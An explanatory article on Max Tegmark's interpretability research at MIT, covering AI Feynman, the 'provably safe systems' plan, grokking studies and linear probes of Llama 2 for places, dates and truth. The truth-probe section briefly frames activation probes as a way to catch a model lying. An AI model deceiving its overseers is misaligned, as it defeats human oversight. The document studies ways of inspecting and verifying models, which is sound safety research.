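# Max Tegmark's interpretability research at MIT and its safety purpose

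## Why did Max Tegmark's research group start studying the inside of neural networks?

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His research group works mainly on mechanistic interpretability, which means working out which features and algorithms inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. He came to the subject after a long career in cosmology, and he presents it as safety research. Its most ambitious aim is to move what a network has learned into ordinary software and prove that the software is safe. Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

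### What a network is, and why its weights explain so little

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the answer on. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following. During training, the computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Tegmark compared the weights to knobs when he explained this in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022) for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

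A neural network's weights are a poor explanation of what it does, even though they determine its behavior and anyone who has them can run it. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and the effect of each one depends on all the others. Training selects them for low error, regardless of whether a person could understand the result.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a description of a network at a level between its raw numbers and its final answer. The basic unit of this description is the feature, a property of the input that shows up in the network's internal activity. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and "this part of the image contains a dog fur-like texture". It also includes a feature for the last word of "Eiffel Tower", from which a language model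 can look up another feature, "is in Paris". Someone who found both features and the weights connecting them would have recovered a small piece of the model's algorithm for recalling facts. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists better understanding and control of AI among the field's hoped-for benefits, but it also lists the risk that the same knowledge could help people build more capable systems.

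### From cosmology to "intelligible intelligence"

Tegmark earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and moved to MIT in 2004. According to his MIT faculty page, he spent his first 25 years as a researcher mainly on cosmology and quantum information, and now focuses mainly on "the physics of intelligence", using physicists' techniques to understand brains and AI systems.

Tegmark was worried about AI before his group began studying the inside of neural networks. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) argued that if everything is an arrangement of particles, then a machine meant to safeguard humanity needs a rigorous account of which arrangements are worth aiming for. Without one, he thought, the future was unlikely to contain humans. The paper was about what goal to give the machine, and the question of how to understand its inner workings came later.

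Tegmark's early machine-learning papers, from 2017 and 2018, dealt with network design and with what deep networks can express. His turn to making networks readable can be dated fairly closely to 18 July 2018, when he gave a talk called "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Stockholm. According to notes Laub took in the audience (*Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018*, 2018), he argued that people can hardly trust AI systems they do not understand, and that the better they understand them, the better their chance of steering them. Laub also noted a puzzle: there are vastly more mathematical functions than there are networks to approximate them, yet networks keep getting the right answer. Tegmark's explanation was that nature uses only a tiny and rather simple subset of the possible functions.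 If he is right, what a network has learned about the world may also have a short description, which makes it reasonable to look for one.

A two-year grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, for a project called *Intelligible Intelligence*, began five days after the talk. The project page describes the technical aim as an algorithm that turns a neural network into the simplest possible conventional code. People could then read the code or analyse it with formal verification tools, which are used to prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. The applications on the page are modest, such as software that recommends probation or computes "risk scores", but Tegmark was still defending the same technical aim seven years later.

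### AI Feynman

The best-known early product of this programme is software for symbolic regression, which means searching for a short formula that fits a table of input values and results. Kepler did this by hand, and *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) recounts that he spent four years and about 40 failed attempts on the data for Mars before he found that the orbit was an ellipse. Doing it by computer is hard because the number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length. An alphabet of s symbols gives sⁿ strings of length n, and trying them all in order could take longer than the age of the universe.

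The program gets round this by breaking a problem into smaller ones. It first uses the units of the variables (metres, seconds and so on) to combine them into fewer quantities without units. It tries to fit a polynomial, and it tries short formulas by brute force. If these fail, it trains a neural network on the data and uses the network to test for hidden simplicity. One such test asks whether the result stays the same when two inputs shift by the same amount:

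f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a)

If it does, only the difference between the two inputs matters, and one variable drops out. Another test asks whether the function splits into two factors that share no variables. For such a function, and for any constants c₁ and c₂ at which it is not zero,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

The program needs the network because its tests use values at points that are not in the table. After each simplification, the program starts again on what is left. For Newton's law of gravitation, it began with nine variables and used their units to cut them to six. It then used the network to find two shift symmetries, which left four variables, and a factorisation, which left two easy problems.

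Udrescu and Tegmark tested their program on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It recovered all of them, while Eureqa, the best software they could find for comparison, recovered 71. Because they had tuned the program on those equations, the better evidence is a set of 20 harder ones that they picked after the tuning, of which it solved 90% and Eureqa 15%. On a collection of rather arbitrary formulas, its success rate fell to 66.7%, as one would expect of a method that relies on the regularities of physics.

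AI Feynman differs from mechanistic interpretability because it uses the values its network returns without examining the weights, and the formula it finds describes the data rather than the network. Tegmark called the result "just a tiny step" in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. AI for science as a whole also did not follow his approach. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) places AI Feynman in a line of formula-finding programs that goes back to BACON, and notes that the field's most prominent success, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, predicts accurately without an explicit formula.

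### The turn inwards, and who did the work

From 2022 the group's papers increasingly studied neural networks themselves. Ziming Liu, then a PhD student, led two studies of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but handles new examples correctly only much later. Wes Gurnee led the work on how language models represent places and dates. On 7 May 2023, Omohundro (2023) gave a talk called *Provably Safe AGI* at a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT, arguing that existing methods of aligning AI were too "soft" to give hard guarantees. The conference was the field's largest yet, but still small enough for everyone there to fit into one group photograph.

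Students and outside collaborators did much of this research. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max* lists 37 publications from 2017 to 2025, some of them workshop and journal versions of the same paper, and Tegmark is the first author of none. He is most often listed last. In machine learning, the first author is usually whoever did most of the work, and the last is usually a supervisor. Liu is first author on seven, including the 2022 and 2023 grokking papers and the one that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks, a type of network meant to be easier to read. Eric Michaud, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, all students in the group, led others. According to *Wes Gurnee*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Gurnee worked under Neel Nanda in that programme and with both Dimitris Bertsimas and Tegmark at MIT, and later joined the AI company Anthropic.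 By contrast, AI Feynman's statement of contributions credits the concept to Tegmark, and the programming and analysis to him and Silviu-Marian Udrescu jointly.

### Why he wants proof

Tegmark gives his reason most directly on his Future of Life Institute profile page, *Max Tegmark*. He would need proof, not just a record of good behaviour, to trust that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, was beneficial, since "no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible".

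Tegmark's favourite illustration is Galileo, who as a boy could catch an apple because the network in his head had learned how apples fly. As an adult he wrote the curve down as an equation, which other people could then check and use. Engineers now program such equations into spacecraft and verify the software before launch. Tegmark wants to do the same with AI by letting a black box learn, then extracting its knowledge and putting it into a system that people understand. But by May 2022, when he recorded the interview, companies had built AI with striking abilities mostly by making the black boxes bigger, with little gain in understanding, which he called the worst-case scenario.

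Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the full plan that September in *Provably Safe Systems*, where they give mechanistic interpretability the goals of diagnosing, improving and guaranteeing the trustworthiness of an AI system. The Tegmark AI Safety Group lists the same three goals on its home page, in order of ambition. Diagnosis requires enough insight into a network to tell whether it will behave as people want. Improvement requires techniques that automatically extract the knowledge a network picked up in training. A guarantee also requires rebuilding the extracted knowledge and algorithms in a form that people can formally verify, which is by far the largest step. A partial picture of a network may well expose a flaw, but it cannot support a guarantee, because the unexamined part might do anything, so for this goal the plan is not to deploy the network at all.

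### Learn with a network, deploy something else

Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish between learning a task and running the result. Neural networks are excellent at learning because their output changes smoothly as the weights change, so at every step the computer can calculate which way to adjust each weight. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training is over, the network loses this advantage and is just one of several ways to carry out the computation. They expect verified software that does the same job to run about as well. Their evidence for this is weak for systems as complex as chatbots, because they cite basic tasks, such as interpolation with few variables, on which older methods beat networks.

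The plan then runs as follows.

1. A neural network learns the task, and in doing so discovers knowledge and algorithms that nobody knew how to program.
2. People, with help from AI, write the specification that the finished software must meet.
3. AI produces conventional code that does what the network does.
4. AI also produces a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple checking program confirms the proof.

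People don't need to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is quick to check, and the checker for one mathematical language is about 300 lines of Python. Eventually, computer hardware would not run powerful software without a valid proof.

The proposal depends on getting from the network to the code, and the paper offers two ways to do this. The first is for an AI to write out what it knows, as language models already do when they program. But Tegmark and Omohundro note that humans are the only species that can put much of their intuitive knowledge into symbols, so an AI might need to reach human level before it could do the same. Some researchers fear that by the time AI reaches that level, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), it would be too late for safety measures.

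The alternative is to have a separate AI study the trained network from outside and extract the algorithm. Extraction relies on mechanistic interpretability, which matters so much to Tegmark because it might produce results before AGI does. Extraction also has an advantage over the study of brains, since the investigator can see every neuron's activity and every connection. But it does require some capable AI. In 2023 people still did most of this work by hand, and the paper calls for AI tools to automate it.

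Tegmark has since grown more hopeful about letting the AI write the code. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on 30 November 2025, he conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. If he is right, more capable systems would be easier to replace with verified code. Even then, AI systems might gain this ability only as they become dangerous.

### The legal demand

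Tegmark also uses the research to support a legal proposal. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given on 9 December 2023, Tegmark (2023) proposed that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal. He compared it to selling a drug with no figures on how many patients will suffer side effects. He had just described a small experiment with Liu, in which their software extracted a program for adding binary numbers from a trained network and they proved the program correct. He offered this as a sign that the approach was "not impossible", and said that this made the proposal easier to defend. The experiment supports only a modest conclusion, since an example from first-grade arithmetic cannot show that AGI developers could ever comply.

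The proposal is also less strict than the one in the September paper, in which hardware would enforce proofs automatically. Regulators' figures on side effects are statistical estimates from clinical trials. If a law required only quantitative bounds, similar estimates could be enough, and a developer might then comply without extracting anything from a network.

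## Why do some networks memorise first and generalise much later?

A network that answers every training example correctly may have learned a rule or memorised the answers, and it contains an algorithm worth extracting only if it has learned a rule. In grokking, the subject of the two studies Liu led in 2022, a network memorises the answers first and learns the rule later in the same training run.

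In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this delay while training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in gaps in tables of modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations. They trained it on half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations and kept the rest for testing. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all the training equations right. Its accuracy on the unseen equations hardly improved for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after almost a million.

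The wait depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, when the networks trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, more than halved the data a network needed compared with most of the other changes they tried. They left it out of the division run to show how late generalisation can start.

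### The arrangement of the numbers

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni, Tegmark and colleagues looked for the explanation in the network's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent one input symbol. Most of their analysis concerns a toy network for ordinary addition. The network looks up the embeddings of the two inputs, adds them and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer.

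Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. The decoder has learned to output 14 when it receives E₆ + E₈. If the embeddings happen to satisfy

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈

then the decoder receives exactly the same input for 5 + 9, and it outputs 14 for a sum it has never seen. Geometrically, the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram. The paper's representation quality index measures how much of this structure a network has:

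RQI = (parallelograms the embeddings form) / (parallelograms they could form)

A parallelogram is possible wherever i + j = m + n. Embeddings spaced evenly along a straight line score 1, and random ones almost always score 0. The researchers could use the embeddings alone to predict fairly accurately how many sums a trained network would get right.

Training tends to create parallelograms because different sums share an answer. If the data contain both 6 + 8 and 7 + 7, the decoder must output 14 for both, and if it never gives one output for two different inputs, the two totals have to coincide. Liu and colleagues turned this into an effective theory, a physicist's term for a simplified description that leaves out most of the detail. They ignored the decoder and treated the embeddings, after standardising their position and scale, as if they were rolling downhill on an effective loss:

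ℓ_eff = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² / Σₖ |Eₖ|²

The average runs over pairs of training sums with the same answer. Under this loss, every departure from the ideal pattern shrinks exponentially, some faster than others. The slowest relevant rate, λ₃, is the grokking rate, and the time to generalise is roughly 1/λ₃. (Two smaller rates, λ₁ and λ₂, are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line of embeddings changes nothing.) With too few training sums, λ₃ is also zero. The data then allow several arrangements, and nothing pushes the embeddings towards the evenly spaced one.

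The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 different addition problems, and the theory predicted that a network would need to train on about 40% of them, or 22, to generalise. Trained networks showed the same threshold. However, the time they took to generalise matched the theory only in trend, and the toy network had an advantage because its designers had built the addition of embeddings into it.

The group also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 without this help. While it was only memorising, a two-dimensional plot of its embeddings showed no pattern. When it reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums, the embeddings formed a circle, as expected for numbers that wrap round. The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove that the circle caused the generalisation.

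They varied the training settings to find out when the delay occurs and sorted the results into four phases, using 90% accuracy within 100,000 steps as the threshold.

| Phase | Training examples | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Pass | Pass less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Pass | Pass, but at least 1,000 steps later |
| Memorisation | Pass | Fail |
| Confusion | Fail | Fail |

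Grokking occurred at training settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorisation. A decoder that learns quickly can memorise answers for disordered embeddings before the embeddings become organised. Liu and colleagues therefore regarded grokking as a symptom of badly chosen settings. In the transformer, they could remove it completely with strong dropout, which switches off random units during training.

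### Omnigrok and the size of the weights

Applying the effective theory requires knowing the ideal arrangement of the embeddings, which nobody knows for photographs or film reviews. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed a more general explanation based on the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

They fixed the norm of the weights at a series of values, trained the network as well as possible at each, and plotted the training and test loss. The training loss was L-shaped, high when the weights were too small and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at a norm w_c. Above w_c, a network can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

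A network that starts at a larger norm w₀ quickly finds weights that fit the training data. After that the training error gives it almost no reason to change, and only weight decay still moves it. If γ is the strength of the decay, the norm shrinks as w₀e^(−γt), so it reaches w_c after

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

If a network's weights start at twice the ideal size, the wait before it generalises is 0.69/0.03, or about 23 units of time, with γ = 0.03, and about 0.7 with γ = 1. The number of training steps also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the waits would be about 77,000 and 2,300 steps.

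Liu and colleagues tested almost exactly this case by training a small network to imitate another of the same design. With doubled initial weights, the network never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of γ = 0.03, and generalised much sooner with γ = 1. With halved initial weights, it generalised quickly at all three settings.

They then produced grokking on data where it does not normally appear:

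- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. The network soon fitted the training images and improved on new ones much later.
- On IMDb film reviews, with 1,000 reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, the network had overfitted within 100 steps but began to generalise only at around 1,000. The change was less sharp than in arithmetic.
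- On QM9, a database of small molecules, they tripled the initial weights, and the test error dropped suddenly after about 10,000 steps.

The molecule network had no weight decay, so the formula cannot give its waiting time. The paper attributes the late improvement to some implicit pressure in training but does not identify it.

Conversely, they nearly eliminated grokking in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. When they started it with slightly smaller weights and held the weight norm constant, its accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together. They argued that networks grok arithmetic with ordinary initial weights because a network with disordered embeddings has to memorise answers individually, which takes large weights, whereas much smaller weights are enough once the embeddings are ordered. In a normal run, the norm did rise during memorisation and then fall below its starting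 value.

### Does the norm have to fall?

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a clear counterexample when they trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm was rising.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to how quickly a network changes its internal features. In lazy training, a network fits the data by recombining the features it had at the start, which may suffice for the training examples but not for new ones. It generalises later, when it learns better features. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier. Kumar and colleagues made grokking disappear by changing only this constant, both on the MNIST task from *Omnigrok* and in a transformer learning modular addition. Large initial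 weights also make training lazy, so on this view *Omnigrok* describes one of several ways to cause the delay.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report generalisation with a rising norm and no weight decay, and say that this refutes the older theory. Their evidence is weaker because the successful networks were learning to imitate the output of a "teacher" network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. The experiment shows that such a teacher can make weight decay unnecessary, but it provides little evidence about how a network generalises without a teacher. Without a teacher or weight decay, their network had not grokked after 15,000 steps, but that may have been too few, since the division network of Power and colleagues needed far longer without weight decay.

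Two studies from 2026 support a role for the norm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied depth, architecture, activation function (the fixed function each unit applies) and weight decay on addition modulo 97. Weight decay mattered most. With weight decay of 0.00001, one type of network memorised but did not generalise within 400,000 steps. At 0.001, it generalised after an average delay of about 25,000 steps, and at 0.002 it could not even memorise.

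They also recorded the norm at the moment of grokking in six networks, with one run each. The norm was similar in the five networks of equal width, although their delays differed greatly. Two networks with the same weight decay but different activation functions took 54,000 and 180,000 steps to grok, but did so at nearly the same norm. This suggests a threshold, but they did not set the norm themselves, so it could be a by-product of whatever causes generalisation.

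In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the weight norm directly. They first trained a network on addition modulo 59 without constraining the norm, and recorded the norm at which it grokked. They then repeated the training and, once the network had memorised its data, rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

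| Norm, relative to free training | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm they tried, so it did not have to reach a threshold norm. But the wait grew roughly exponentially with the norm. Up to about 1.25 on this scale, each increase of 0.1 slightly more than doubled the wait. A researcher who stopped training at 20,000 steps would have concluded that a high norm prevents generalisation. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

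These results conflict with the strict version of *Omnigrok*, in which the norm must fall to a particular value before the network can generalise. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which a large norm slows generalisation. The weaker version also fits the counterexample from Kumar and colleagues, who used a different training method without weight decay and expect large weights to delay the learning of features.

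The weaker version also has limits. Truong and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared in a transformer with layer normalisation and returned when they removed the normalisation. Layer normalisation is a common component that rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size, so much of the weights' overall size no longer affects the output. In a task outside modular arithmetic, the network had to find which few of many inputs determine a yes-or-no answer. Holding the norm high in that task caused no more delay than weak weight decay would.

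Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, question how far grokking extends beyond such tasks. They analysed a network's last layer separately from the features that layer uses. In arithmetic, the features improved gradually throughout the long wait before accuracy jumped, while the last layer stayed fitted to the training examples. The features therefore change more early on than the lazy-training account implies. But the researchers regard the MNIST case as an artefact of its unusual set-up, which made the features worse early in training. If they are right, one of the main examples of grokking on ordinary data is a different phenomenon that produces a similar curve.

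### One task, several algorithms

Even a network that has clearly generalised may not have learned the expected algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out how one transformer performed modular addition, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), another study with Tegmark, showed that similar networks often do it differently.

Nanda's algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock, places each number on a circle and adds angles. For addition modulo p, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/p. The network combines the two positions with the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, such as

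cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. This requires multiplying one input by the other. A transformer can do that through attention, which combines information from different positions in its input.

The Pizza algorithm uses the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both equal 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and that of 6 and 10 in the direction of 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on that line, so the network only has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls on. Its score is

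|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor comes from a weakness in the algorithm. When two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The networks compensated by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite.

Both algorithms put the numbers on circles and can reach perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues needed other tests to distinguish them. They compared a standard transformer with one that had constant attention, both trained on addition modulo 59.

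- **Sensitivity to each input.** The Pizza begins by averaging the inputs, so a small change to either one should affect the score equally. On their measure of this symmetry, the fixed-attention network reached 99% and the standard one 33%.
- **Distance between the inputs.** In the Pizza, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart a and b are. A measure called distance irrelevance is low when this dependence is strong. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.
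- **Fit to the formulas.** When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

The fixed-attention network was therefore running the Pizza, and the standard one fitted the Clock. As the researchers gradually strengthened attention in other networks, the usual algorithm switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and some networks may have mixed the two. Many used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did around a tenth of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the study of their algorithms for later work.

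These results suggest that a network's mechanism cannot reliably be inferred from its task. The problem was simple modular addition, the training data were the same and the answers were all correct, yet the algorithm depended on design details and random starting weights. A familiar pattern inside a network is not enough to identify its algorithm either. Manir and Rupa, for example, concluded from similar wave-like patterns in the embeddings that two of their networks had learned the same solution, but a Clock and a Pizza would both show such patterns. People have to test an explanation on the particular network they intend to use, and any method for extracting algorithms automatically would have to do the same.

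### What it offers for safety

These papers discuss safety only briefly. Liu and colleagues end theirs by suggesting that such theories, if successful, could make models "more transparent and predictable", which they call crucial for the safety of advanced AI. Zhong and colleagues expect interpretability to help create safe systems, though they too note that it could help build more accurate ones.

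Grokking shows why predictability matters, because a safety test partway through training could miss an ability that appears long after the training error has stopped changing. The gradual improvement that Chou and colleagues measured is encouraging because it suggests that developers could anticipate such a change by looking inside the network.

It is much less clear whether language models grok during training. In 2022, Liu and colleagues saw no clear sign of it in large ones. They suggested that the best representation of language may be too messy to produce a sharp change, and that a pre-trained model does not have to learn its representations from scratch for each new task. The 2026 grokking experiments do not settle the question, because they used small networks on arithmetic, permutations, yes-or-no puzzles and handwritten digits. But the result on layer normalisation, which nearly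 all language models use in some form, is a reason to doubt that their total weight norm would be a useful warning sign.

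## Do language models hold readable representations of places, dates and truth?

The networks in the grokking studies were small enough for researchers to work out much of the algorithm each one used. Language models are far larger, so the group began with the simpler question of whether these models hold particular pieces of information in a form people can read.

Researchers usually look for these representations with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. To look for latitude, they run thousands of place names through a language model and record the activations for each name. They then fit the probe's weights to predict latitude from those activations, without changing the language model, and test the probe on names left out of its training.

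A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model's activations, but the model may not use it. The probe might also combine several simpler features that the model never combines. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and check whether its output changes to match.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They collected between about 20,000 and 40,000 names for each of six datasets, three of places and three of dated people, works and events. For every name they recorded the activations at its last token, a token being a word or piece of a word. They then chose the probe's weights W to minimise

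‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and the second term discourages large weights, which tend to fit noise. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The scores below come from a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | 7B, linear probe | 70B, linear probe | 70B, nonlinear probe |
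|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units, was barely more accurate than the linear one, so the linear probe captured nearly all the information that either could find.

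Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe could be creating the world map itself. If the model had only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, the probe could learn each country's latitude from its training data and build the map from those features. To test for this, they left out one country at a time and retrained the probe. On an error measure where 0.5 is chance, the 70B model's error for the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to place missing countries in the right direction but not in the right spot. Leaving out a century of historical figures made hardly any difference (0.115 against 0.119), while leaving out a New York borough brought the error close to chance. They called the results weak evidence for a real map, because features for regions larger than a country could also produce them.

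They also looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. In the 7B model, they fixed one such "time neuron" at various values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written, and the predicted decade changed. They also switched off a "space neuron" and looked at the ten predictions that worsened most. In five of them, the word to be predicted was "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. These experiments provide evidence that the model uses these neurons, which a probe alone cannot show. But a neuron that matters for predicting "Europe" may respond to a region rather than to coordinates.

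### How much do word associations explain?

In *Muddles about Models*, Marcus accepted the paper's results but not its conclusion, arguing that correlations "aren't causal, semantic models". The version he was answering referred to "literal world models". The later version claims only the "basic ingredients" of a world model.

The more damaging objection came from a control experiment in Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which ran the same probes on static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, so no network processes the name. The probes reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.59 on places worldwide and years of death, against 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Barenholtz then used static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas each had their own. On the names that had such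 a vector, R² rose to 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death. Llama scored about the same on dates (0.82) but higher on places (about 0.9), with a typical error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the static vectors. The comparison somewhat favours the static vectors, because Barenholtz matched each name to the right entity and the vectors came from Wikipedia, the source of much of the data.

Barenholtz also showed that a probe can achieve a high R² without locating places within their countries. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the predictions from Llama 2's activations correlated only weakly with the places' true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). When he removed everything in the activations that identified the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the new probe ordered places within countries better,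 with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could explain, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore seems to hold some geography finer than country labels, although this might come from richer word associations than the static vectors capture.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word associations would produce maps and timelines in the first place. Suppose that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. In the table of these frequencies, every row is then the same pattern shifted by one place, and a table like that breaks down mathematically into waves. Month number m gets the coordinates

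a₁cos(2πm/12), a₁sin(2πm/12), a₂cos(4πm/12), a₂sin(4πm/12), …

The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so the first two coordinates arrange the months in a circle. The same reasoning gives a curved line for historical years, which do not wrap around, and slow waves across the map for places. A linear probe can recover a place's location from these waves.

The predicted shapes matched those in word vectors and in language models. The circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted the data on months appearing together, because words like "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. However, their proofs cover only word vectors, while a language model also adapts to context, such as whether "May" is a month or a verb.

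*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) treats such structure as "grounded information about the real world", and finds that longitude appears nonlinear. "Grounded" seems too strong if co-occurrence alone can produce the structure. But a model could still use a map that comes from word statistics, so the interventions, which test whether it does, matter more than the pictures.

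### A direction for truth

Truth matters more than geography for judging whether a model is trustworthy. Developers might catch a model lying if they could tell from its activations that it represents its own statement as false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Llama 2 represents truth, using simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Some of their datasets negated statements with "not" or joined them with "and" or "or".

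To find where to look, they first swapped activations between a prompt containing a true statement (Toronto is in Canada) and one containing a false statement (Chicago is in Canada), to see which swaps changed the model's verdict. The activations that mattered were at the city's name, the end of the statement, including its full stop, and the end of the prompt.

They plotted those activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements fell into visibly separate groups. The direction from false to true was often, but not always, similar across datasets. For example, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

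Next they tested whether probes transferred. In the larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. To check whether such a probe detects truth or merely plausible text, they also trained probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These did worse than chance where truth and plausibility conflict, as they often do in negated statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability of any country to France, which would make the statement false.

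Finally, they intervened. For this they introduced the mass-mean probe, whose direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

An invented example with two-number activations shows how it differs from logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe. Suppose the true statements are at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and the false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0). Adding θ to the false statement at (2, 3) moves it to (4, 3), exactly where a true statement is. Logistic regression would choose the direction (1, −1), because the first number minus the second is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. That sorts all four perfectly, which θ alone does not. But moving the false statement along (1, −1) takes it to (3, 2), where no statement of either kind lies. The best direction for sorting statements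 can thus be a poor one for changing them. (When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean probe for the spread of the points, which improves its sorting.)

They gave the model Spanish translations to label TRUE or FALSE and shifted its activations along each probe's direction. If D is the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect of shifting false statements is

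(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

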